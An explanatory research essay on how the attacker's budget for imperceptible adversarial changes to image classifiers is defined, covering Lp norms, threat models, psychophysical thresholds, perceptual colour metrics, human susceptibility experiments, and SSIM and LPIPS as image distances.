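# Can the Limit on Imperceptible Adversarial Changes Be Defined, and Can a Defender Know It Before Training?

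## What is an adversary's budget, and what is unknown about its metric?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed its colour values up or down by 0.007, which they describe as imperceptibly small, and GoogLeNet labelled the new picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

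To pick the direction of each nudge they used the gradient of the network's training loss $J$, which shows for every colour value whether raising it or lowering it increases the loss:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class, $\theta$ the network's weights and $\epsilon$ the size of the nudge to each input. Each nudge has little effect alone, but a unit that computes a weighted sum of $n$ inputs can shift by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of its weights. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs, so nudges of 0.007 can shift the sum by roughly a thousand times the average size of the weights.

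To claim that a classifier withstands such changes, researchers have to state which changes count, and they usually do so with a metric and a budget. A metric is a rule that gives a distance between any two inputs. The distance is zero only if the inputs are identical, it is the same in both directions, and going through a third input never makes it shorter (the triangle inequality). The budget is the largest distance the attacker may move the input from the original. For the panda, the metric was the largest change to any single value and the budget was 0.007.

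That metric belongs to a family, the Lp norms, which measure the size of a change $v$ pixel by pixel:

$$\|v\|_p = \left(\sum_i |v_i|^p\right)^{1/p}$$

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists three distance metrics in common use. L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, L-infinity is the largest single change, and L0, which is not strictly a norm, counts the changed values. The three can disagree sharply about which of two changes is larger. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and stored as 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. According to *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019), the typical L-infinity budget on this dataset is 8/255. Changing every number in an image by that amount gives an L-infinity size of 0.03 and an L2 size of 1.74. Turning one black pixel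 white in the original image instead gives almost the same L2 size, 1.73, but the L-infinity size is 1, about thirty-two times larger, and the L0 size falls from 3,072 to 3. The arithmetic alone doesn't show which ranking better matches what people see. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly, declined to say which was best, and left constructing a good one to future work.

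A metric and a budget together pick out a perturbation set, meaning all the altered versions of an input that the attacker may use. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2021), in *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets*, write this set as $\mathcal{U}(x)$ and allow it to be anything at all; the rotated copies of an image form one too, without any Lp norm. The robust error of a classifier $h$ is then the expected worst case over the set:

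$$R_{\mathcal{U}}(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sup_{z \in \mathcal{U}(x)} \mathbf{1}[h(z) \neq y]\right]$$

For each example $x$ with correct class $y$, the attacker searches $\mathcal{U}(x)$ for some $z$ that the classifier gets wrong. The bracket equals 1 if such a $z$ exists and 0 otherwise, and the robust error is the average of this value over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. In practice researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a given attack. This can overstate the classifier's robustness, since the attack may miss a $z$ that exists.

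The standard defence, adversarial training, aims at the same quantity with a smooth loss $L$ in place of the 0-or-1 count. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast it as a contest between the defender's choice of weights and the attacker's choice of an allowed altered input $z$, which in the notation above is:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{z \in \mathcal{U}(x)} L(\theta, z, y)\Big]$$

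Mądry and colleagues' training program moves an image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls it back to the nearest allowed image if it is no longer allowed, and repeats. It then updates the weights on the altered image instead of the original. Their best networks in 2017 kept 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and more than 89% on the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, against the strongest attacks the team tried. The pulling-back step needs an explicit metric, because the program must compute which images are allowed. They used an L-infinity ball, intended it to capture perceptual similarity, and named better notions of similarity as a direction for later research.

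### Why the attacker needs a limit

*Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) points out that an attacker with no limit on its changes can replace an instance of one class with a well-formed instance of another. If the attacker replaces a cat with a dog, any good classifier labels the image "dog", and the formula for robust error counts that as a mistake because $y$ is still "cat". When $\mathcal{U}(x)$ contains every image, any classifier that ever uses both labels has a robust error of 1. The defender therefore does best by ignoring the image and always naming the more common animal.

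A limit on the changes an attacker can make is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker is assumed to want, know and be able to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, asks for a threat model because scientific claims must be falsifiable. It argues that without one, claims of robustness are often either impossible to falsify or trivially easy to falsify. A defender who promises robustness to "small" changes without naming a metric can dismiss every successful attack as not small, while a promise of robustness to all changes can be refuted by replacing the picture with a different one.

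Carlini and colleagues hold attackers to the defender's stated threat model too. If a defender claims robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an L-infinity size below 0.1 does not by itself refute the claim, because such a change to a CIFAR-10 image can have an L2 size of 5.5. They still consider the example useful, because it suggests that the defence may be of limited use in practice. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) and *Physical AI* (2026) also require an explicit threat model for an attack result to be meaningful, and *Physical AI* adds that success rates under different threat models are not directly comparable.

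A testable claim needs an exact perturbation set. One is easy to specify, such as an L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, but nothing guarantees that the attacker will stay inside it. Carlini and colleagues concede that Lp threat models are highly limited but defend them as useful exercises. They argue that a classifier that fails against Lp changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic settings too, though one that withstands them may still fail in those settings. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls the norm ball a threat model and "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

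### Two questions that Döttling and colleagues set aside

Changes that a person cannot detect might alter a few pixels, or shift or turn the whole picture slightly. Döttling and colleagues conclude that no single metric captures this kind of change exactly. They use "target metric" for the one that actually measures the attacker's budget, but set aside whether "the correct metric can be characterized" and whether "it will be known at training time". To study the harm this uncertainty causes, they construct a classification problem that a small model can solve robustly if the defender knows the target metric during training, but not if the attacker chooses the metric afterwards.

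Their theorem does not depend on the answer to either question. Every metric in it is a fully specified weighted count of changed features, and the defender's only difficulty is not knowing which one the attacker will choose. A target metric can therefore be fully definable and still be unknown to the defender before training. Whether the defender can learn about it in time depends on who moves first. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) observes that an attacker who moves first, with a procedure that does not depend on the defender's model, has in effect fixed a distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. Most papers on defences assume that the defender moves first and has to be ready for whatever follows.

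The reverse case also occurs. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, define a perturbation set informally as the inputs considered equivalent to $x$, and note that for many real changes nobody could write this set as equations. Changes of lighting are an example. Yet photographs of one scene under different lamps are easy to collect, and from pairs of this kind Wong and Kolter trained a generator $g$ that turns an image and a short code $z$ into an altered image. The learned perturbation set is everything $g$ produces from codes up to a certain length. Such a defender has no description to start from but does have data before training. (A distance creeps back in all the same: to check that the learned set covers the real changes, they ask whether it contains an image close to each real one, in a measure such as mean squared error.)

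| | Available to the defender during training | Not available during training |
|---|---|---|
| **Has a written description** | An L-infinity ball of radius 8/255, agreed beforehand | One metric from a known class, which the attacker chooses after training |
| **Has no written description** | Changes of lighting, through pairs of photographs | Changes that nobody would notice, where the defender has no sample of what the attacker will use |

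An unknown budget is a milder problem than an unknown metric. A defender who knows only the metric can still train across a range of budgets, but that range can't be defined without the metric. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) confirms that ordinary adversarial training at one budget carries over poorly to others, and presents a single model that performs well across a wide range of budgets, including some absent from its training. The model still needs the budget as an input, and the paper leaves the case where the budget is unknown to future work.

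### Imperceptible changes and label-preserving changes

It is not fully settled what "the correct metric" should capture. An imperceptible change is one that people cannot detect under stated viewing conditions, whereas a label-preserving change can be obvious as long as people would still give the input the same class. Gilmer and colleagues draw nearly the same distinction between "indistinguishable" and "content-preserving" perturbations. Their example of the second kind is someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture or films a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter. Viewers notice the alteration immediately but accept it as long as they can follow the fight. The spectacles that defeat face recognition and the graffiti that defeats a traffic-sign classifier, both of which Wong and Kolter cite, are also visible.

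The argument about cats and dogs supports only the weaker of these limits, that $\mathcal{U}(x)$ must not contain inputs whose true class differs from that of $x$. It does not rule out a stop sign with a sticker on it, which is still a stop sign. Whether a real attacker has any reason to stay invisible is a separate question about how people attack systems. Carlini and colleagues justify the usual small budgets by assuming that small changes preserve the true class. Döttling and colleagues instead start from changes that a human observer should not notice.

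Authors often switch from one standard to the other, sometimes within a few pages. Goodfellow and colleagues justify a tiny budget by the precision of 8-bit images, arguing that a classifier should not react to differences that the file format discards. On MNIST, though, they use a budget of 0.25, a quarter of the way from black to white, because the digits are essentially ink or no ink and people read the altered ones without difficulty. That is a good reason to expect the right label, but not to think the change is invisible. Jordan and colleagues write that small rotations and spatial transformations can fool a classifier and remain imperceivable. Their experiments allow rotations of up to $\pi/24$ (7.5 degrees) and shifts of up to 3.2 pixels, a tenth of the width of a CIFAR-10 image. Someone who sees only the altered picture may well suspect nothing, but would surely notice the change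 with the original beside it, so a claim of imperceptibility has to specify the viewing conditions.

The two standards also depend on different things. What people can detect varies with the observer, the screen and the time allowed, but not with the classifier's task. Label preservation depends mainly on the task. Rotating a photograph does not change its label when the classes are cat and dog, but it can when the classifier must tell whether the photograph is upright. A metric that is right under one standard could therefore be quite wrong under the other.

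### What the defender may know

Dai and Mittal (2022), in *Learner Knowledge Levels in Adversarial Machine Learning*, a short workshop paper, give the second question a more exact form. The defender chooses a learning algorithm $A$ and applies it to the training data together with a set $K$, which holds whatever the defender knows about the attack. The result is a classifier $h = A(D_{\text{train}}, K)$. The attacker then applies a procedure $P$, which takes an input, its label and the classifier and returns an altered input, and the defender wants the expected loss on the altered inputs to be small:

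$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(h(P(x,y,h)), y)\right] \leq \epsilon$$

(Here $\epsilon$ is a tolerated loss, not the attacker's budget.) Under full knowledge, $K$ contains $P$ itself. The defender can analyse $P$ mathematically, as certified defences do to prove robustness to a particular type of change such as L2, or query it with an input and a model to get an adversarial example. Dai and Mittal count adversarial training as full knowledge used through queries. Under partial knowledge, $K$ contains only approximations $P'$ of the true procedure. In their example, the defender knows that the attacker will make only imperceptible changes but has no model of imperceptibility, so uses a collection of Lp attacks, or attacks limited by LPIPS, an image distance that compares the internal activations of a neural network.

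The full-knowledge category is wider than its name suggests because it includes defenders who can only query $P$ and might be unable to describe it. How much query access helps depends on who answers the queries. Montasser and colleagues, who study learning from such queries, remark that someone still has to specify $\mathcal{U}$ to program a perfect attack oracle (a procedure that always finds an allowed change that fools the model, if there is one). A defender therefore cannot build this oracle for imperceptible changes until someone has defined which changes are imperceptible, and has to get examples from people or real attackers instead.

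Dai and Mittal place most practical defenders at the level of partial knowledge, where guarantees are limited. They interpret the theory of Montasser and colleagues as showing that a defender can learn to withstand further attacks generated by the approximation $P'$, but say it is unclear whether this extends to the true $P$. They also describe a defender between their two levels, who has approximations and a small number of queries to the real attack. This happens when a new kind of change appears after a model is in use and the defender wants to adapt the model without starting again. In 2022, they knew of no work on this case.

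## Can "too small for a person to notice" be written as a metric?

The just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person can detect, and psychologists have measured it for more than a century. *Modelling, Measuring and Compensating Color Weak Vision* (2015) describes the procedure for colour. An observer adjusts a second colour in one direction until it looks different from a fixed test colour. Repeating this in many directions marks out the small region of colours that look the same as the test colour.

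The edge of this region is blurry, because someone who makes the same comparison twenty times will usually see the difference on some trials and miss it on others. Researchers describe this with a psychometric function, which gives the probability of reporting a difference for each size of change. The probability rises smoothly, so the experimenter has to choose a point on the curve as the threshold.

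A textbook model of detection shows how much depends on that choice. Suppose a viewer sees an original and an altered picture and must say which one is altered. Each picture produces a noisy impression of how altered it is, and the viewer names the picture with the stronger impression. If the noise follows a bell curve, the probability of a correct answer for a change of size $s$ is

$$P(s) = \Phi(s/\sigma)$$

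where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ grows with the noise. With no change at all, the viewer guesses and is right half the time. The probability reaches 75% at $s = 0.67\sigma$ and 90% at $s = 1.28\sigma$. A laboratory that uses the 90% point will therefore report a just-noticeable difference almost twice as large as one that uses the 75% point, for the same viewer and the same pictures.

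No change is strictly undetectable in this model. A change of $0.05\sigma$ still yields 52% correct answers, although it takes about 2,500 answers for that rate to be two standard errors above guessing. Real vision may have a threshold below which people detect nothing, but it would be hard to distinguish experimentally from a very shallow slope. So anyone setting a limit on imperceptible changes has to decide how often people may notice them.

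The measured limit also depends on the question observers are asked. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space* (Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues, 2026), eight observers adjusted a colour until it looked notably different in quality from a reference colour, not just barely different. The resulting regions were about ten times larger than discrimination thresholds.

### What the threshold depends on

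Koenderink and colleagues found that the regions of their eight observers had very similar shapes and differed mainly by one overall scale factor per person. If the same held for whole pictures, one metric would work for all observers and only the budget would change. But all eight reported normal colour vision. For people with weak colour vision, *Modelling, Measuring and Compensating Color Weak Vision* fits a separate metric to each person's thresholds.

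Whether a person can see a change depends partly on viewing distance, because the eye responds to angles. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) seated people 61 cm from a screen and showed them pictures 15.24 cm wide, which filled 14.2 degrees of the visual field. If such a picture is 256 pixels across, a pattern that alternates from one pixel to the next repeats about nine times per degree. From twice the distance, it repeats about eighteen times per degree. Contrast sensitivity, the reciprocal of the faintest contrast a person can detect, peaks at a few repetitions per degree and falls steeply for finer patterns. A change that is visible at 61 cm can therefore be invisible at twice that distance. Where the viewer is looking also matters, because resolution is high only in about the central five degrees of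 the visual field. Elsayed and colleagues note that the eye cannot detect a change in the periphery that requires sharp vision.

The rest of the picture also affects the threshold. In an effect called masking, a busy texture can hide a change that would stand out against a clear sky. Elsayed and colleagues observed informally that their altered images exploited dark regions, where a small change in pixel values can look larger. *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries* (2020) goes further, treating colour as a property of a stimulus together with its surround.

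Visible-difference predictors are programs that take these viewing conditions as inputs. HDR-VDP-2, from 2011, takes the brightness of both pictures in physical units and the number of pixels per degree of visual angle, and estimates the probability that a viewer would detect a difference in each part of the picture. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) lists it among the alternatives to distances that disagree with human vision. ColorVideoVDP, from 2024, extends the approach to colour and video. These predictors let a researcher specify the viewing conditions that a claim of imperceptibility leaves out. A defender would still have to assume a screen and a viewing distance, because the people who eventually see the picture may use any screen.

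### Do judgements of sameness obey the axioms?

Plain grey pictures can have levels from 0 (black) to 255 (white). If people miss a difference of 2 levels but see a difference of 4, then 0 looks like 2, and 2 looks like 4, but 0 does not look like 4. Looking the same is therefore not transitive. If it were, nobody could tell black from near-white, since 127 steps of 2 levels lead from 0 to 254. *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination* (Luce, 1956) makes the same point with 401 cups of coffee, each very slightly sweeter than the one before. A drinker who dislikes sugar has no preference between neighbouring cups but clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

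This rules out only a metric that must be zero whenever two pictures look the same, because the triangle inequality would then force the distance from 0 to 4 to be zero as well. A threshold avoids the problem. If the metric is the ordinary difference in grey level, a budget of 2 allows the changes from 0 to 2 and from 2 to 4 but forbids the change from 0 to 4. The attacker can't get around this by taking many unnoticed steps, because the budget limits the distance from the original picture.

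Laidlaw and colleagues apply such a threshold to a true perceptual distance $d^*$, which they define as how different two images appear to humans. They call two images indistinguishable when $d^*(x, x') \leq \epsilon^*$. The grey-level example shows that $d^*$ cannot be appearance in quite the everyday sense, because some pairs that look exactly alike must have a positive distance. Presumably it must reflect something like the probability that a person would detect the difference.

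Symmetry is less certain to hold. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, reported that people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China to North Korea, which no distance can reproduce. This may not carry over to imperceptible changes, because those people were comparing concepts, with one country as the standard, whereas a viewer with two pictures side by side only has to say whether they differ. An asymmetry seems more likely when the viewer sees the original first and then has to remember it.

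Laidlaw and colleagues also remark that $\epsilon^*$ may depend on the input, and this can make imperceptibility one-sided even though $d^*$ is symmetric. Suppose a busy photograph has a threshold of 5, a smoother version has a threshold of 3, and the distance between them is 4. Changing the busy version to the smoother one then counts as imperceptible, but the reverse change counts as perceptible. This makes little sense for a side-by-side comparison, which is the same in both directions. The threshold would have to depend on the pair instead.

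If the relation is one-sided, no metric with a fixed budget can represent it, because the distance between two pictures is the same in both directions. Letting the budget vary with the original works in some cases, including the example above, but not in all. It fails when, for three pictures A, B and C, people accept B but not C as a copy of A, C but not A as a copy of B, and A but not B as a copy of C. The distance AB would then have to be smaller than AC, AC smaller than BC, and BC smaller than AB, which is impossible. A defender could still work with such a relation, because a perturbation set doesn't have to come from a metric.

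### A metric exists, but it may be useless

Now fix the viewers, the screen, the distance, the viewing time and the cut-off on the psychometric function, and suppose that "cannot tell apart" is symmetric under those conditions. Then there is always a metric that captures it exactly:

$$d(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ and } x' \text{ are identical} \\ 1 & \text{if they differ but people cannot tell them apart} \\ 2 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

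The distance is zero only for identical images, and it is symmetric because the relation is. The triangle inequality holds because any detour from $x$ to $x'$ through a third image has two legs of length at least 1, and no direct distance is larger than 2. With a budget of 1, the perturbation set of $x$ contains exactly the images that people cannot tell from $x$. The grey levels also satisfy the triangle inequality, since 0 and 2 are at distance 1, as are 2 and 4, and 0 and 4 are at distance 2.

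Nobody can compute this metric for a new pair of images without showing the pair to people. Döttling and colleagues ask whether the correct metric can be characterised, but this question is only interesting if "characterise" means giving a computable description that also holds for pairs nobody has judged.

Such a metric would have to hold for nearly all pairs of images. Koenderink and colleagues estimate that sampling colour space at only ten steps per axis gives 1,000 reference colours, and that testing each in just six directions requires about 6,000 psychometric functions. A single patch of colour has three numbers, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, so the same grid would contain $10^{3072}$ reference images. Any usable metric must therefore generalise from a tiny sample, which is possible only if human judgements have a lot of regular structure.

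Döttling and colleagues conclude that no single metric captures undetectable changes exactly. Taken literally, this does not follow from the variety of those changes, because the 0-1-2 metric depends only on whether people can see a change and so covers all of them.

A narrower version of the claim is right. An Lp norm depends only on the pixel-by-pixel difference between two pictures, so it gives the same difference the same size whatever picture lies underneath. Masking makes the same difference visible in one picture and invisible in another. No norm can be exact, then, and neither can any other formula that takes only the pixel difference as its input. The formula has to look at the pictures themselves, as HDR-VDP-2 and LPIPS do. (Laidlaw and colleagues tested LPIPS against people's judgements of which altered images looked different.)

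Changing the viewing conditions also changes which pairs people can tell apart, so each set of conditions has its own exact metric. This is a difficulty for a defender who doesn't know the conditions, but a single metric is still possible. One could count a change as imperceptible if people miss it under at least one set of conditions on a list. That relation is symmetric too, so the same construction applies. However, it may count far too many changes as imperceptible, because a change that is invisible from across the room can be obvious up close.

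### Colour as a test case

If a computable description of perceived difference exists anywhere, it ought to exist for patches of plain colour, which have only three dimensions and a long history of measurement. The traditional approach starts from just-noticeable differences. Around each colour $x$, the thresholds determine a matrix $G(x)$, which works as a local ruler for a small step $dx$:

$$\|dx\|^2 = dx^\top G(x)\, dx$$

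The ruler may change smoothly from one colour to the next. The distance between two colours far apart is then the length of the shortest path between them, measured with the local ruler at every point. Mathematicians call a space with this structure Riemannian.

Koenderink and colleagues measured such local rulers across the colours that ordinary screens display. They tested 35 reference colours in 14 directions each, fitted an ellipsoid to the region around each one, and interpolated between the ellipsoids to get a computable description that also covers colours nobody judged. The regions vary in size and shape across colour space, so equal differences in screen values do not look equally large, even for plain patches. The description is valid only for eyes adapted to the kind of background the team used, and it concerns the larger, notable differences.

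Koenderink and colleagues write that colour space has no generally accepted perceptual metric. The current standard formula, CIEDE2000, measures colour difference locally, but they judge that it does not define a globally consistent metric. *Mathematical Foundations in Visualization* (2019) also illustrates non-metric behaviour in the formula.

Adding up local steps may also overestimate large differences. *The non-Riemannian nature of perceptual color space* (Bujack, Teti and colleagues, 2022) reports that people perceive a large colour difference as less than the sum of the small differences that make it up, an effect known as diminishing returns. People in the experiment saw three greys and judged which of two was closer to the third. Brainard's commentary *Proximity matters* (2022) describes the two models used to analyse their answers. One placed the greys along a line so that distances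 add up, as a Riemannian space requires for points on a shortest path. The other allowed an extra function to compress large distances, and it predicted held-out answers substantially better.

Brainard found the test compelling but raised two caveats. The experimenters assumed that the shortest path between two greys runs through other greys, which is plausible, but they had not established it. They also pooled answers from many people online, and the pooled data could conceivably break the rule even if each person's own judgements obey it.

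Bujack suggested in a statement from Los Alamos National Laboratory that an ordinary geometry might suffice with an added function that compresses long distances, though her team could not yet prove it. Stark, Turton and Bujack (2025), in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space*, then tested two more lines, one from green to pink and one from blue to orange. Each of the 755 participants judged 60 sets of three colours. Diminishing returns appeared along both lines, but a compressing function fitted to one line predicted answers on the other less well, so a single function of distance alone seems not to be enough. Stark and colleagues chose lines on which several earlier measures agreed about the shortest path, which partly addresses Brainard's first caveat. They pooled answers across people, so the second caveat still applies. They do cite an earlier comparison in which in-person and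 online participants gave consistent results for greys.

The "non-Riemannian" result from the colour experiments rules out a particular way of computing large distances from small ones, but it doesn't rule out a metric. The triangle inequality requires the direct distance from A to C to be at most the sum of AB and BC, and diminishing returns make it strictly less. If $d$ is any metric and $f$ is a strictly increasing function with $f(0)=0$ that flattens out as distances grow, such as the square root, then $f(d)$ is also a metric. It produces the same perturbation sets as $d$, with the budget relabelled from $\epsilon$ to $f(\epsilon)$.

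An attacker who must stay imperceptible makes small changes, for which local distance measures should work best. But the attacker may change thousands of pixels at once, and experiments on single patches don't show how people combine many tiny differences into one judgement. Brainard concludes from the results that if familiar ideas of distance fail even for a system as simple as colour, researchers should be careful about applying them to other kinds of perception.

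### Changes that people miss but that still affect them

A person who cannot detect a change may still respond to it. Elsayed and colleagues tested whether adversarial changes made for neural networks affect people who have little time to look. They computed the changes against ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does. The 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering random patterns that interrupt visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The changes were up to 32 levels out of 255, large enough to notice on the screen.

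As a control, the experimenters flipped the same change upside down before adding it to the picture. This keeps the amount of noise almost the same but breaks the match between the change and the image. Of the 35 people who sorted cats and dogs, 29 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the clean ones, and 22 were less accurate on the adversarial pictures than on the flipped controls. In another test, neither answer was correct. For example, people might see a picture of an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three pairs of classes.

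People with unlimited time generally named the right class, so Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled the viewers without changing the true class. They added that if someone fooled people who had unlimited time, researchers would need a better source of true labels than human viewers.

*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), by a team that includes most of the earlier authors, tested smaller changes under ordinary viewing. Its first experiment probably reuses the data of Elsayed and colleagues, since the number of participants is the same in total and for each pair of classes. In three new experiments, each with nearly 400 people online, participants saw two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they wanted and chose the one that looked more like a given class. The changes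 were at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels out of 255.

The most telling of these experiments showed participants two versions of the same picture, such as an omelette, with one changed towards "cat" and the other towards a different class. In some blocks participants chose the more cat-like version, and in others the version more like the other class. General damage to one picture can't explain the result, because answers for the same pair changed with the question. Averaged over all sizes of change, people's choices agreed with the networks 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With a change of only 2 levels, people's agreement was 52%, while that of a network not used to make the changes was 85.3%. The human effect was tiny but, with so many participants, statistically reliable.

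An earlier dispute gives some reason for caution, because it shows how much the results of testing people on adversarial images depend on the answer options they get. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often anticipate the label a network will give to an adversarial image. Dujmović and colleagues (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, replied that the agreement was weak and fell to near chance once they controlled for the choice of images and answer options. Many of those images were conspicuous, such as patterns resembling television static, so the dispute bears only indirectly on changes of 2 levels.

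Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants which picture looked more like a cat, a question people can answer without noticing any specific difference. Yet a consistent preference, however slight, means that the visual system registered the difference between the two pictures. On the psychometric function, 52% is above chance but well below any threshold a laboratory would normally use. "People respond no differently" is therefore a far stricter standard than "people rarely notice".

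The usual budgets do not meet the stricter standard. The typical L-infinity budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 is within the range that Veerabadran and colleagues tested, though their photographs were larger, at 256 by 256 pixels or more. Their participants made relatively few mistakes when naming the class of a single altered picture, even with changes of 16 levels. Such changes therefore preserve the label for people, but they still pull people's choices slightly in the direction the attacker intended.

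## How closely do existing image distances track what people notice?

A 32 by 32 colour picture has 3,072 values. Brightening all of them by 8/255 has an L2 size of about 1.7, almost the same as turning one black pixel white. If the picture consists of alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide, moving the stripes one pixel to the right turns every black value white and every white value black. This change has an L-infinity size of 1 and an L2 size of $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55.4$, the largest L2 distance possible between two pictures of this format.

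The brightened picture looks almost unchanged, and someone who saw it alone would have no reason to suspect a change. The white pixel is easy to spot in a dark area once the picture is enlarged, though it could get lost in gravel. The shifted stripes look like the same stripes. L2 therefore gives nearly equal sizes to the brightening and the white pixel, which differ a lot in visibility, and gives the largest possible size to the stripe shift, which hardly anyone would notice.

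An Lp norm measures how much each value changes but ignores whether the value went up or down and where it lies in the image. Brightening the left half of a picture by 8/255 and darkening the right half by the same amount creates an edge down the middle, which would stand out against a clear sky. Scattering the same increases and decreases at random creates a faint grain. Every Lp norm gives both changes the same size as brightening the whole picture by 8/255.

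Photographs show the same problem as the stripes, but less extremely. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) discusses small photographs of a dog and a horse that became adversarial examples after a slight shift and rotation. The altered pictures still look much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, the L2 distance is at least 15.83 and the L-infinity distance is at least 0.87. A budget large enough to allow these changes would also allow many others. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) shows an MNIST 7 and 9 that are only 3.21 apart in L2, and reports that L0, L1 and L2 can all place digits of different classes closer together than a digit and a noisy copy of itself.

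### Can a small norm hide a large visible change?

Sharif and colleagues also tested the opposite failure in three online experiments, one for each common norm, with 399 people. Participants saw either unaltered pictures, pictures altered to fool only a neural network, or pictures altered to fool people as well. The two kinds of alteration had similar or equal norms. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 pictures.

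In the L0 experiment, a member of the team edited 75 handwritten digits in a photo editor, changing 4.48% of the pixels on average, or about 35 out of 784. People named 95% of the original digits correctly but 3% of the edited ones, and they were nearly as confident in their answers for the edited digits. An automatic attack on the network changed slightly more pixels, 4.90%, and people named 97% of the digits it altered correctly.

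The L2 experiment used CIFAR-10 photographs, and every altered picture was at a distance of exactly 6 from its original. People correctly named 93% of the originals, 89% of the pictures altered to fool the network, and 57% of those altered to fool people as well. With an L-infinity limit of 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%.

These limits are large. An L-infinity size of 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255, three times the typical budget for CIFAR-10, and an L2 size of 6, spread evenly, changes every value by 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues concede that lower limits might make it impossible to fool people. They also asked participants to name the picture rather than look for a change. A wrong answer almost certainly means the change was visible, but people can correctly name a picture with a glaring change. The experiments therefore show that the norms allow obviously visible changes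 at these sizes, but not how far the budget must shrink before such changes disappear.

### SSIM compares windows instead of single values

The structural similarity index, or SSIM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2004, compares small windows of two pictures. If the windows have mean brightness $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$, variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, and covariance $\sigma_{xy}$, the score is

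$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + c_2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2}$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. The score for a whole picture is the average over its windows. It is 1 for identical pictures and can fall to nearly $-1$.

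A measure of visibility has to take account of the picture underneath the change. SSIM does, but not always in the right way. With the usual constants, brightening a plain mid-grey window by 8/255 gives a score of 0.998, while brightening a plain black window by the same amount gives 0.09, even though a step from level 0 to level 8 is faint on most screens. SSIM also fails on the stripes as badly as L2 does. The shifted pattern is the exact opposite of the original in almost every window, so the score is close to $-1$.

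Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 for the shifted and rotated horse. They also found that two pictures of different animals scored 0.89, higher than the 0.77 for one of those pictures and a copy with added noise.

### How LPIPS computes a distance

LPIPS, short for Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity, compares images using the internal activations of a neural network. A convolutional network processes a picture in layers, and each layer outputs a grid. Each position in the grid holds one number per channel, which measures how strongly a particular pattern occurs there. Early layers tend to respond to edges and colours, later ones to textures and parts of objects.

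Laidlaw and colleagues run both pictures through the network and collect the activations from several layers. At each grid position, they divide the list of channel values by its own Euclidean length, so that every list has length 1. They then divide everything in layer $l$ by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the width and height of that layer's grid. Finally, they join all the numbers into one long vector $\phi(x)$ and take the ordinary Euclidean distance:

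$$d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

Squaring this shows what the scaling does. If $\hat{g}_{l,i}(x)$ is the normalised list at position $i$ of layer $l$, then

$$d(x,x')^2 = \sum_l \frac{1}{w_l h_l} \sum_i \|\hat{g}_{l,i}(x) - \hat{g}_{l,i}(x')\|_2^2$$

Each layer contributes its average squared difference per position, so a layer with a large grid does not outweigh one with a small grid. The distance also has a maximum. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, Laidlaw and colleagues use five layers whose activations are never negative. Two vectors of length 1 with no negative entries have a squared distance of at most 2, so the total distance over the five layers cannot exceed $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2.

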